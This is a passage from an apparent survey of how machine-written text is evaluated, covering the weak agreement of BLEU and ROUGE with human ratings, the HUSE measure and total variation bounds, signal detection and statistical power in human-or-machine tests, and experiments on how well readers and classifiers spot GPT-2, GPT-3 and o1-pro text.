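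In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) compared 21 automatic metrics on 2,460 sentences. Three systems generated the sentences for a spoken dialogue system from short lists of facts about restaurants and hotels. Three crowdworkers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality.

Novikova and colleagues found that, for individual texts, the highest correlation between any word-based metric and human ratings was 0.30, for single-word BLEU and informativeness on one of the datasets. Random scores reached 0.09. The study also tested whether metrics could tell which of two sentences about the same facts people had rated higher, or whether the ratings were tied. The metrics were right 31% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores.

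One restaurant system's output, "i but i but i but", received very low overlap scores and human ratings. The sentence "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello" got the top human rating, but its average overlap score, converted to the same 1-to-6 scale, was only 1.4 because the reference was worded differently, as "the donatello has internet".

These cases fit the general pattern that overlap scores follow human ratings more closely for bad sentences than for good ones. For sentences that people rated as uninformative, overlap scores correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.5. For average and good sentences, the correlation barely reached 0.2. The overall results were weak partly because people rated 79% of the sentences as good for informativeness. Oliva and colleagues describe a similar problem with summaries, where scores from different versions of ROUGE differed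 more for highly rated summaries. Poor agreement on good sentences is a serious limitation today, because current language models rarely write sentences as bad as "i but i but".

Novikova and colleagues found the metrics more dependable for whole systems, though they compared only three pairs. In all three, the system with more word overlap also had the higher average rating for informativeness. But for quality, which they defined as grammar and fluency, the system with more overlap was rated higher in only one pair, by 0.01.

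The crowdworkers agreed with one another only moderately, so noisy ratings may have lowered these correlations. That explanation does not work for *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), which tested metrics on single replies in conversations from Twitter and from technical support chat channels for the Ubuntu operating system. Volunteers rated how well 100 replies from each source fitted the conversation. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers into two random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at about 0.95.

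The usual four-word BLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with the Twitter ratings and 0.12 with the Ubuntu ratings. The Ubuntu correlation was not significantly different from zero. Only four replies had a four-word BLEU score meaningfully above zero, so even the Twitter correlation came mostly from the smoothing.

Liu and colleagues give an example of why word overlap fails for dialogue. One speaker suggests seeing a movie. The real reply was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and a system might answer "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the BLEU score would be zero. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better on constrained tasks where the content is fixed, as Reiter and Belz had found with weather forecasts.

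### Stories and paragraph-length answers

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, the main test for fiction, to check 72 automatic metrics against human judgement. For each of 96 short prompts, the dataset has one story by a person and one by each of ten systems, 1,056 in all. Three people rated every story for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

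*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) summarizes the results of Chhun and colleagues. The metrics matched human judgements more closely for systems than for single stories. The better metrics included chrF, which measures overlap in runs of characters instead of words, and BARTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how probable a text is. Chhun and colleagues nonetheless stressed the weaknesses of the metrics they tested, and the summary notes that human ratings remain advisable.

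Overlap with a reference story therefore carries some information about which systems write better. But the comparison covers only ten systems, and the best was a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The human-written stories also had higher ratings than the machine-written ones on all six criteria. A metric that can rank these systems may not be able to rank today's much better ones, for the reason Novikova and colleagues found in restaurant listings.

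Researchers have also studied long-form question answering, in which a system writes a paragraph or more in reply to an open question such as "What causes traffic?". Many of the questions come from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The usual overlap score for this task is ROUGE.

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested ROUGE-L without human ratings. They compared the scores of answers that should clearly do badly with those of answers that should do well, such as a second human answer to the same question. The gap was very small, and even the good answers scored low. They suspected this was because the answers were long and each question had a huge number of acceptable ones. They suggested scoring each sentence separately and combining the results, with penalties for short or repetitive answers.

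In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts in seven fields chose the better of two answers to questions in their own field. None of the automatic metrics tested predicted their choices.

*LFQA-E* (2024) objects that the experts in that experiment judged the answers without reference texts or clear criteria, which may have been unfair to the metrics and made the judgements less reliable. The paper therefore collected references that experts had checked and tested 17 metrics again, but they still failed to pick the better answer reliably.

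In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025), people rated 2,079 answers from language models for correctness and informativeness. An answer's style and length and the type of question all biased the automatic scores, although finer-grained evaluation reduced this bias for some metrics.

*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether metrics, given a sample of one author's writing, could pick which of two other texts of the same kind was by that author. The texts ranged from Reddit posts of about 40 words to short stories of about 1,300. BLEU was right 70% of the time, and the best model judge, GPT-4.1, was right 81% of the time. This result supports BLEU as a rough measure of similarity in style, but an author's favourite words and phrases recur in bad writing as well as good, so it doesn't show whether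 BLEU measures quality.

### Why researchers still report BLEU

Yang and colleagues measured how far practice has followed this evidence. They collected 14,171 papers from four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three language models read each paper and recorded whether its authors generated text and whether they evaluated that text with automatic metrics, model judges or people. A fourth model checked and corrected the answers. After leaving out tasks such as code generation, where running the output shows whether it is correct, they had 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks.

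Researchers also read 110 of the papers themselves. The models' final answers matched theirs 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the question, while two human readers matched each other 80% to 92% of the time. Nearly all the models' errors were false positives. Many involved papers that were not about text generation, and the later filtering removed some of those papers.

About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers. Its share fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, when COMET appeared in 39%. BLEU was also the most common automatic metric in dialogue papers, years after Liu and colleagues found almost no support for its use there. ROUGE and BERTScore, a metric that compares word meanings, were the main metrics in summarisation papers.

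Yang and colleagues also checked 50 papers by hand to see whether authors explained what their metrics were supposed to measure. Two readers agreed that the authors had done so for only 21% of the 183 metrics, and for only 12% in the case of BLEU. The few authors who explained BLEU disagreed on what it measured, and their answers included coherence, relevance and how well a text kept the original content.

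Researchers have reasons to keep reporting BLEU. Yang and colleagues point out that many older datasets supply a single reference text, and measuring overlap with it is quick and gives the same result every time. Researchers also need BLEU scores to compare a new system with earlier papers that reported them.

Cost is another reason to use automatic scores. Reiter and Belz describe an evaluation of computer-written letters to help people stop smoking, which involved 2,000 smokers, took 20 months and cost £75,000. More typical studies of whether texts helped people cost about £20,000 over six months. Asking people for ratings is cheaper, but experts are hard to recruit, and a few raters with unusual tastes can mislead a developer. An automatic score avoids that problem. It can also help developers find a system's worst outputs, as Novikova and colleagues noted.

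These are good reasons to use BLEU while developing a system, or to report it beside other results, but they do not make it a valid measure of quality in tasks where it has failed validation. Reiter and Belz compare it to the SAT, which American universities relied on for admissions even though it was a poor predictor of students' results over a whole degree. People are tempted to use both, despite knowing their limits, because they are quick and cheap and look impartial.

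Yang and colleagues end with a checklist for authors:

- For open-ended generation, acknowledge that overlap with a single reference penalises valid paraphrases, and treat BLEU and ROUGE as secondary baselines.
- Add or substitute a metric that compares meaning.
- Name the quality that each metric is supposed to measure, and don't use word overlap to support claims about coherence or factual consistency.
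- Check model judges against human ratings, and keep human experts for sensitive criteria and those on which the models do badly.

Under these rules, a paper on a story generator could still report a BLEU score, but it would need other evidence to claim that the stories are coherent.

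## What a human-or-machine test can show in theory

Developers often use human readers to get evidence that BLEU cannot provide. If readers in a Turing-style test do no better than chance at telling machine text from human text, developers may conclude that the system writes as well as people do. One way to check that conclusion is to work out what a perfect judge's failure would prove, and then how much real readers differ from that judge.

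### The best possible judge

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, define the ideal test as one in which a judge sees a text and says whether it came from human writing or from the model. A fair coin toss decides the source, and the judge knows exactly how likely each source is to produce every possible text.

Write p_H(y) for the probability that the human source produces text y, and p_M(y) for the model's probability. The judge's best strategy is to name whichever source is more likely to produce y. The judge is then wrong only when the text came from the less likely source, so

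lowest possible error = ½ × Σ min(p_H(y), p_M(y)), summed over all texts y.

The sum measures how much the two sources overlap. Statisticians measure the opposite, how far apart they are, with the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |p_H(y) − p_M(y)|.

The overlap and the distance add up to 1, so twice the lowest error, which Hashimoto and colleagues call L*, is

L* = 1 − TV.

If the two sources are identical, TV is 0, the judge can only guess, and L* is 1. If they have no text in common, the judge is never wrong and L* is 0. (A footnote in the paper leaves out the ½ in the definition of TV, but the proof in its appendix includes it.)

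Suppose only three stories are possible. People write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the model writes them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so L* is 0.8 and the best possible judge is right 60% of the time.

A high L* would be strong evidence, because TV is also the largest possible difference between the two sources in how often a text has any given property. If L* were 0.98, TV would be 0.02, so the share of stories with a coherent plot could differ by at most two percentage points, as could the share with a good ending. The model would write about as well as the people it was compared with, and with about as much variety.

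### Why readers fall short of the best judge

A reader knows roughly what people write but not what the model is unable to write. Suppose people produce 1,000 good sentences equally often, and a model produces only one of them. If half the test sentences come from each source, a judge who knows this does best by answering "machine" for that one sentence and "human" for the other 999, and is wrong once in 2,000 tries on average. A reader who doesn't know it and sees one sentence at a time finds them all equally human and can only guess. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that this reader would have the same 50% error rate with a perfect model. A model that copies sentences from its training data also passes, since people wrote them.

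Readers might notice how similar the outputs are if they saw many together, as with the 100 continuations of Kafka's story. But showing each reader many texts is expensive, and researchers sometimes remove similar texts before the test. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) had a model write 30 poems, selected 18 partly to avoid near-duplicates, and tested readers on those.

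The reader of a finished text also cannot control the evidence. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the total variation formula to conversations and notes that an interrogator can choose questions that people and machines are likely to answer differently. Good questions increase the total variation and so lower the best possible error.

### HUSE

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a practical way to approximate the best judge, which needs only two numbers for each text, its probability under the model and its probability in human writing. Researchers can often calculate the first from the model. To estimate the second, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was, from invalid to very typical, and averaged the ratings. They checked this substitute on short Reddit comments, where the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often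 a comment occurred.

Their score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), combines the two numbers. For each task they took 100 human and 100 model sentences and plotted each by its average rating and the model's log-probability per word. A simple classifier then guessed the source of each point from its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate.

Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives a second score, which shows how well the model would do if people were the only judges. The gap between the two scores measures missing diversity, because it comes from differences that only the model's probabilities reveal. The diversity score is 1 plus HUSE minus the ratings-only score. (For single news sentences, the paper prints 1.02, but this formula gives 0.98.)

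| Task and method | Ratings only | HUSE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news stories, temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Headlines for news stories, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Last sentence of a short story, temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Last sentence of a short story, copied from training data | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Replies to Reddit comments, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
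| Replies to Reddit comments, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Single news sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines look much better to people. The ratings-only score rose from 0.58 to 0.92, so a judge with only the ratings would be right 54% of the time. But HUSE fell from 0.53 to 0.26, so a judge who also had the model's probabilities would be right 87% of the time. The model had stopped producing many headlines that people write. For example, raters found the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" exactly as typical as the model's own headline for the story, but the model was very unlikely to generate it, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and general manager.

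The copied story endings are an extreme case of the same problem. The software picked the most relevant ending from its training data, and raters found these endings harder to tell from the real ones than endings written by a model. The classifier made no mistakes once the probabilities were added.

A low HUSE shows that a model differs from the human source, but when the score is high, a judge with more information might still find a difference. Hashimoto and colleagues' classifier was right 57% of the time on news sentences, which gives a HUSE of 0.86. This means only that the best judge would be right at least that often.

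### What blocks HUSE on longer text

Every task in the table involved writing a single sentence. Even the story task required only the ending of a given story.

Novels take too long to read for human ratings to be practical, but reading time is a smaller problem for single pages. At two minutes per page, having 20 people rate each of 200 pages would take about 130 hours in total.

The ratings are a bigger problem. Common Reddit comments recur often enough for researchers to count them and check that people's sense of typicality matches the counts. Almost no page of prose occurs twice, so there are no useful counts to check the ratings against. It is also unclear how a reader should rate the typicality of a four-page ghost story, and a story might get a low rating because it is original.

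The model's log-probability per word also becomes less informative, because it is an average. A contradiction in the plot may make only a few words in a thousand improbable, so it hardly changes the average.

Finally, HUSE needs the model's probabilities, and many commercial systems return only text. Even with full access to a model, researchers can't easily calculate the probability of a story that the system planned, drafted and revised, because many plans and drafts could have led to the same final text. HUSE is therefore practical mainly for short texts sampled directly from a model whose probabilities are available.

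### Why longer text should be easier to judge

A longer text gives the judge more evidence. Suppose some quirk, such as ending on a list of three, appears in 10% of human sentences and 20% of machine sentences. Given one sentence, the best judge answers "machine" if the quirk appears and "human" if it doesn't. The judge is right about 20% of machine sentences and 90% of human ones, or 55% on average.

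In 50 sentences, a human text contains the quirk about 5 times on average and a machine text about 10 times. If the sentences are independent, the best rule is to answer "machine" when the quirk appears 8 times or more. This rule correctly identifies about 81% of machine texts and about 88% of human texts, so the judge is right about 84% of the time. With 200 sentences, accuracy rises to about 98%.

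Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) show more generally, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that as long as the two sources differ at all, the best judge's error approaches zero as the number of independent samples grows. In their formula, halving the TV between single sentences roughly quadruples the number of sentences the judge needs. They also trained a simple classifier on human and machine passages. It scored a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one 73% of the time when it saw one passage from each source and 97% when it saw two, compared with 50% by chance.

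Sentences in real text are not independent, because a writer who uses a quirk once may repeat it for a whole paragraph. If the 50 sentences form ten paragraphs of five, and each paragraph has the quirk in every sentence or in none, the judge has only ten independent observations. The best possible accuracy then falls from 84% to 68%. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that dependence between sentences raises the number of sentences a judge needs. Schnell adds that extra text can never make the best judge worse, but it need not bring the error to zero. That depends on how the two sources differ in the added text.

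Readers don't come close to using all this evidence, because they don't know which quirks to look for or how common each one is, and few count anything while reading a story. Given 50 independent sentences, a reader who knew the right quirk but noticed only half its occurrences would be right at most 76% of the time.

Software finds differences that readers tend to miss. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) studied the common practice of restricting a model to its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). Depending on the rule, 8% to 18% of the tokens human writers had chosen were outside the permitted set, so the model could not have picked them at that point. A classifier that used only a text's predictability and how little it repeated short runs of words ranked a machine text as more machine-like than a human one about 97% of the time. Most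 of the models were several years old, and these two statistics do not measure writing quality.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues found that classifiers could identify machine-written social media replies with 70% to 80% accuracy, even after the researchers had tuned the models to sound human. They suggest that when human judges mistake such text for human writing, the limits of human perception may be the reason.

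### Bias and sensitivity

The share of machine texts that readers call human depends partly on how readily they call any text human. A reader who answers "human" 90% of the time will call nearly every machine text human, even the clumsy ones. Signal detection theory separates this bias from sensitivity, the reader's ability to tell human and machine text apart.

Let H be the share of human texts that readers call human and F the share of machine texts that they call human. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

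d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when readers can't tell the texts apart, and 3 is close to perfect. The bias, c, is negative when readers lean towards answering "human". The table shows results for two invented readers and the LeakGAN questionnaire, with accuracy calculated for equal numbers of human and machine texts.

| Judges | Human texts called human | Machine texts called human | Accuracy | d′ | c |
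|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reader | 95% | 80% | 58% | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Strict reader | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Questionnaire, LeakGAN | 65% | 55% | 55% | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| Questionnaire, SeqGAN | 65% | 24% | 71% | 1.11 | 0.17 |

If a paper reported only the machine texts, its pass rates would be 80% with the lenient reader and 40% with the strict one, even though the lenient reader can partly tell machine texts from human ones and the strict reader can't. Accuracy is also misleading when a reader has a strong bias. With the same d′ of 0.80 but no bias, the lenient reader's accuracy would be 66%.

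Researchers can largely avoid this bias by showing a human text and a machine text side by side and asking which one a person wrote. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, participants judged 96 single texts and also chose between pairs of comments. Results from the two formats are not directly comparable, because a pair gives the reader more information. In the standard model, an unbiased reader with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time on single texts and 76% on pairs.

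A d′ below zero means that judges perceive a real difference but interpret it backwards. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that a bias towards "human" affects all texts alike, so it can't make human texts seem more machine-like than machine texts. Laubrock found such reversed judgements when language models judged the texts. People made a similar error in Jones and Bergen's live Turing test, where participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 passed, but it was still distinguishable from the person, since someone who reversed every answer would have been right 73% of the time.

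### When chance-level guessing shows equivalence

A small test may fail to detect readers' real ability to tell human and machine text apart. Many papers nevertheless conclude that readers can't do so because their accuracy did not differ significantly from 50%. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of 65% of people preferring one system to another. A test with 100 people will find a significant difference more than 80% of the time, and a test with 25 people only about 30% of the time. They also surveyed human ratings of generated text at one 2019 conference. The most common design, with 3 raters for each of 100 texts, had too little power to detect anything but large differences.

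Under the heading "Machine poetry is indistinguishable from human poetry", Tohar and colleagues report that 50 humanities students and graduates, judging six poems each, labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the machine poems as human. The readers' average accuracy was 51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44.8% to 57.2%. This result is compatible with pure guessing, but also with readers who are right 57% of the time. If readers' true accuracy were 55%, a test with 300 independent guesses would detect that they do better than chance only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 780 guesses.

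To show equivalence, researchers must first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

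Choosing the margin is a matter of judgement. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. A narrower margin requires more data. If readers are guessing, a test needs about 860 independent guesses for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is within 5 percentage points of 50%, and about 2,400 to show that it is within 3. Researchers can also calculate the narrowest margin that their data support, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). For the poem test, that margin is about 6 points.

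Two results that are both "not significant" can mean different things. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) compares ratings of machine-written and human-written news on scales of 1 to 5, with an equivalence margin of 0.20. The quality ratings differed by 0.04, which was not significant, and the equivalence test passed. Readers' willingness to read such news in future differed by 0.16, which was also not significant, but the equivalence test failed, so the study leaves open whether there is a real difference.

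Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they make trivial differences statistically significant. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of texts, one by a writer who had been warned about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. Across 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time, a highly significant result that would not have been significant with only 300 comparisons.

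These calculations assume that every guess is independent, but guesses about the same text are not. Another thousand readers for the LeakGAN questionnaire would have made the result for the same 20 LeakGAN sentences more precise, but shown little about the system's other sentences. To support a claim about a system, a test needs many texts as well as many readers.

Average accuracy can also hide skilled readers. If one reader in ten is right 90% of the time and the rest guess, average accuracy is 54%, and a small test would probably find no difference from chance. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) therefore calculates d′ for each participant to check whether a near-chance average hides some good judges.

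### Indistinguishable and good

Even the ideal test compares a model only with the human texts that the researchers chose. If those texts are poor, a model that matches them perfectly is poor too. Some of the real sentences in the LeakGAN questionnaire, for example, read oddly out of context. Schnell also points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on the fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different texts, so a model could match one of these writers and still be easy to tell from the others.

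A model that writes better than the people it is compared with also does badly on the ideal test. Suppose 10% of human stories are excellent, and a model writes only stories like those, with the same variety. TV is then 0.9, so the best judge is right 95% of the time and L* is 0.1. A model that wrote only stories like the worst 10% would get the same score. The test measures how different the texts are, and researchers need a separate judgement of quality to know which is better.

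Hashimoto and colleagues partly allow for this, because their reference texts need not represent ordinary human writing. Experts could define the reference, and it could even be better than anything people usually write. If the reference contained only excellent stories, the model in the example would score 1, and a model that repeated one excellent story would still score close to 0. But the experts would first have to decide which stories are excellent, so the test would depend on the kind of quality judgement it was meant to replace.

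## Experiments in which readers guess who wrote a text

Real readers fall short of the best possible judge by widely varying amounts. In some experiments they do no better than chance, and in others a few readers are almost never wrong. Much of the variation comes from who the readers are, what they read and how the researchers produced the machine text.

### Readers and software on the same excerpts

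Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested how well people and software could detect text from GPT-2. They collected 150 excerpts of ordinary web text and 150 generated by GPT-2. Each reader first saw the opening 16 tokens and guessed whether a person or a machine had written them. The excerpt then doubled in length and the reader guessed again, and so on until all 192 tokens were visible.

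The first readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They guessed correctly about half the time, even on the longest excerpts. More than 70% of their "definitely" answers were "definitely human", although half the excerpts came from GPT-2.

Ippolito and colleagues then gave the same task to university students, after going through ten examples with them as a group. The students grew more accurate as the excerpts lengthened and were right 71.4% of the time on the full 192 tokens. The best students reached 85% or more. Students differ from crowd workers in many ways, so the experiment can't show that the ten examples caused the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

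Two raters picked at random agreed on 59% of excerpts, about the rate expected if each were right 71% of the time and made mistakes independently. A majority vote of three such raters would be right about 80% of the time.

For the classifier, Ippolito and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model from Google, on hundreds of thousands of labelled excerpts. They trained a separate version for each of three ways of sampling from GPT-2. The table compares these versions with the students on full-length excerpts.

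| How GPT-2 chose each token | Students | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| From all possible tokens | 71% | 79% |
| From the likeliest tokens that together have a 96% probability | 77% | 81% |
| From the 40 likeliest tokens (top-k sampling) | 64% | 88% |

Texts generated with top-k sampling were the hardest for the students to identify as machine-written, but the easiest for the classifier. Top-k sampling stops the model from choosing the odd words that people notice, but the text then contains too many common words, which software can detect by counting but people don't notice. At the start of a top-k excerpt, the 500 most common tokens had up to 80% of the probability, while in human text the same share was spread over at least 1,100 tokens.

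The students recognized a machine-written passage that the classifier had mistaken for human writing. It called Atlanta the "information hub of the nation's capital". They also mistook some genuine web text for machine writing because it contained leftover formatting from the page.

The version of the classifier trained on top-k text was right only 44% of the time on text sampled from all possible tokens, which is worse than guessing. Changing one sampling setting, with the same model, shifted the students' accuracy by 13 percentage points, so their result described GPT-2 at a particular setting.

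### GPT-3 and untrained readers

With GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, ordinary readers' accuracy fell back to about chance. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes an experiment in which models of eight sizes wrote articles of about 200 words to match 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website. Around 80 people in the United States tried to tell each model's articles from the real ones. Excluding "I don't know" answers, accuracy was 76% for the smallest model and 52% for the largest (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%).

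The developers also included a deliberately bad model to check that participants were making an effort. Participants judged its articles correctly 86% of the time, so the 52% does not come from people clicking at random.

Since Ippolito and colleagues had found that readers are better at identifying machine text when it is longer, the GPT-3 team ran a second test with 12 world news stories from Reuters and machine versions averaging about 500 words. Accuracy was 52% again, but the confidence interval was wider, from 48% to 57%, so a small gain is possible. The extra 300 words gave an ideal judge more evidence, but these readers made little or no use of it.

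The averages hide large differences between articles. Only 12% of readers who gave an answer recognized a GPT-3 article on a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written. The article readers identified most easily was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo, and only 61% recognized it, although a television host in it tells him three times in a row, "You can change your mind." The test used 25 headlines, so choosing a few different ones could have changed the average noticeably.

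Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, studied how untrained readers decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. For each of three kinds of text (stories, local news and recipes), they used 50 written by people, 50 by GPT-2 and 50 by GPT-3. They cut each text off at the end of the sentence in which it passed 100 words. The 780 Mechanical Turk workers each rated five texts and explained their answers.

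Workers correctly guessed whether a person or a machine wrote a text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. In the GPT-3 groups, workers answered "human" about two thirds of the time. Workers were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, choosing "definitely" for roughly half their answers with each.

Clark and colleagues then sorted 150 of the explanations from the GPT-3 groups. Nearly half the reasons were about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only a quarter were about what the text said. Readers cited formality, spelling mistakes and clarity both as signs of a human writer and as signs of a machine. One reader thought a machine wouldn't understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written that story.

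Other research has found that these instincts mislead people in a consistent direction. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that readers tend to take a text for human when it is more grammatical, uses shorter words and contains more common word pairs. The human texts actually showed the opposite pattern, though their words were only slightly longer. A system that sticks to familiar phrases is therefore more likely to pass as human, and it also tends to score higher on BLEU when the whole test set is used as the reference.

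Clark and colleagues next tested three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers, using the same GPT-3 texts. Workers who got written advice to look for repetition and factual errors and to ignore grammar and style were 52% accurate. Those who practised on three texts and saw the correct answers with explanations were 55% accurate. Those who practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine text, were 53% accurate. Only the second method produced a statistically significant gain overall, and that gain was not significant in any single genre.

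The practice did change how people read. Half the reasons they gave now concerned content, up from a quarter. It also made them more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose to about 64%, a larger gain than the five-point rise in accuracy. Readers of literary text were similarly overconfident in *The Pure Poet*, where 422 people across two studies judged GPT-2's continuations of classic authors' opening lines beside human ones and were often wrong.

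### A game of finding the switch

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) tests whether readers can tell where a text switches from human to machine writing. Its online game, RoFT, shows a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. The passage starts as human writing, and usually a machine writes everything after some point. The player stops the game at the first sentence that seems machine-written. Stopping at the actual switch earns five points, minus one for each sentence of delay. Stopping too early earns nothing.

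The players were students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania, and most of the machine text came from versions of GPT-2. Dugan and colleagues removed players who had exploited the scoring, which left 21,646 rounds. Players found the exact point of the switch 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 1.31 for random play.

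When a passage contained machine text, players stopped on a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time. But a player who always waited for the last sentence would have scored 100% on this measure, and some students discovered that this strategy earned points without effort.

In 214 rounds, the passage switched to an unrelated news article instead of machine text. Dugan and colleagues expected players to spot this easily, but they averaged only 2.75 points. Part of the machines' apparent skill in such games therefore comes from readers not paying attention, or being reluctant to stop early when early stops earn nothing.

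The experiment also offers evidence on whether people can learn to detect machine text. One group of students got the same course credit regardless of their scores. The other earned credit in proportion to their points and received a detailed guide to the errors that language models make. Scores rose with the number of rounds played in the second group (a correlation of 0.53) but not in the first (−0.05). Because the second group received both the reward and the guide, the experiment can't separate their effects. In a survey afterwards, the best predictor of a player's score was whether the player reported having read the guide, though more motivated students may also be more likely to read it.

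Recipes were easier to judge than news or stories. A recipe begins with a list of ingredients, so a player can notice when a later step adds cream that isn't on the list. A short news item or the opening of a story establishes far fewer facts that later text could contradict. Readers can only find a contradiction if they remember the earlier passage it conflicts with.

### Readers who work with machine text

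*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that some people can distinguish human from machine writing well. The study used English non-fiction articles of under about 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, a commercial model wrote another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers judged five batches of 60 articles, half of them machine-written, without knowing that the articles came in pairs.

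Four readers who seldom used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, judged the first batch. They flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Five readers who regularly used language models for writing and editing flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones. Sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) was about 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the second. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, at 4.0 versus 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

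Across all five batches, a majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong about one of the 300 articles. The readers got no feedback during the experiment. The machine-written articles in the second batch came from a different company's model, and in the third the researchers used software to paraphrase them sentence by sentence. For the fourth batch they used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the fifth they used o1-pro again, with instructions to avoid the signs of machine writing that the readers had listed. Pangram, a commercial product, was the only automatic detector in the study as accurate as the vote.

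Russell and colleagues selected these five people for their accuracy because they were looking for the upper limit of human performance, and this restricts what the result means. One of the five had done almost perfectly in a pilot. The researchers then recruited ten more people who edited machine text, used language models often and worked as editors or writers. These ten took a test of five articles that most of the pilot's readers had got wrong. Five of them passed, and four of those went on to judge at least 90% of the first batch correctly. The other six did not qualify, although they had the right background. The later batches are a fairer test because they were not used to select the readers.

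Individually, the five readers caught between 59% and 97% of the machine articles. The weakest took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, which worked until the test included o1-pro, a model that writes more informally. This reader caught 17% of o1-pro's articles in the fourth batch and none in the fifth, while the other four did about as well as before. A vote protects against such failures when the voters rely on different clues, as these readers did. One looked for characters called Emily or Sarah, names that appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles, and another looked for quotations in which every expert sounds the same.

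The pilot also included stories from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. The less experienced readers identified 62.5% of the machine stories, a higher rate than for articles. But the human writers typed "u" for "you" and wrote in capitals, and nobody had asked the model to imitate that. Such a mismatch makes machine text easier to spot but doesn't show how well the system tells a story.

### Thirty recent studies

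Most recent experiments have not used such readers. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people judged text, images or voices. Ramos screened the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records in one database, so the review may have missed some studies. Twenty-one of the studies tested text, and they provided 24 accuracy estimates. Only two of these estimates had a confidence interval entirely above 50%.

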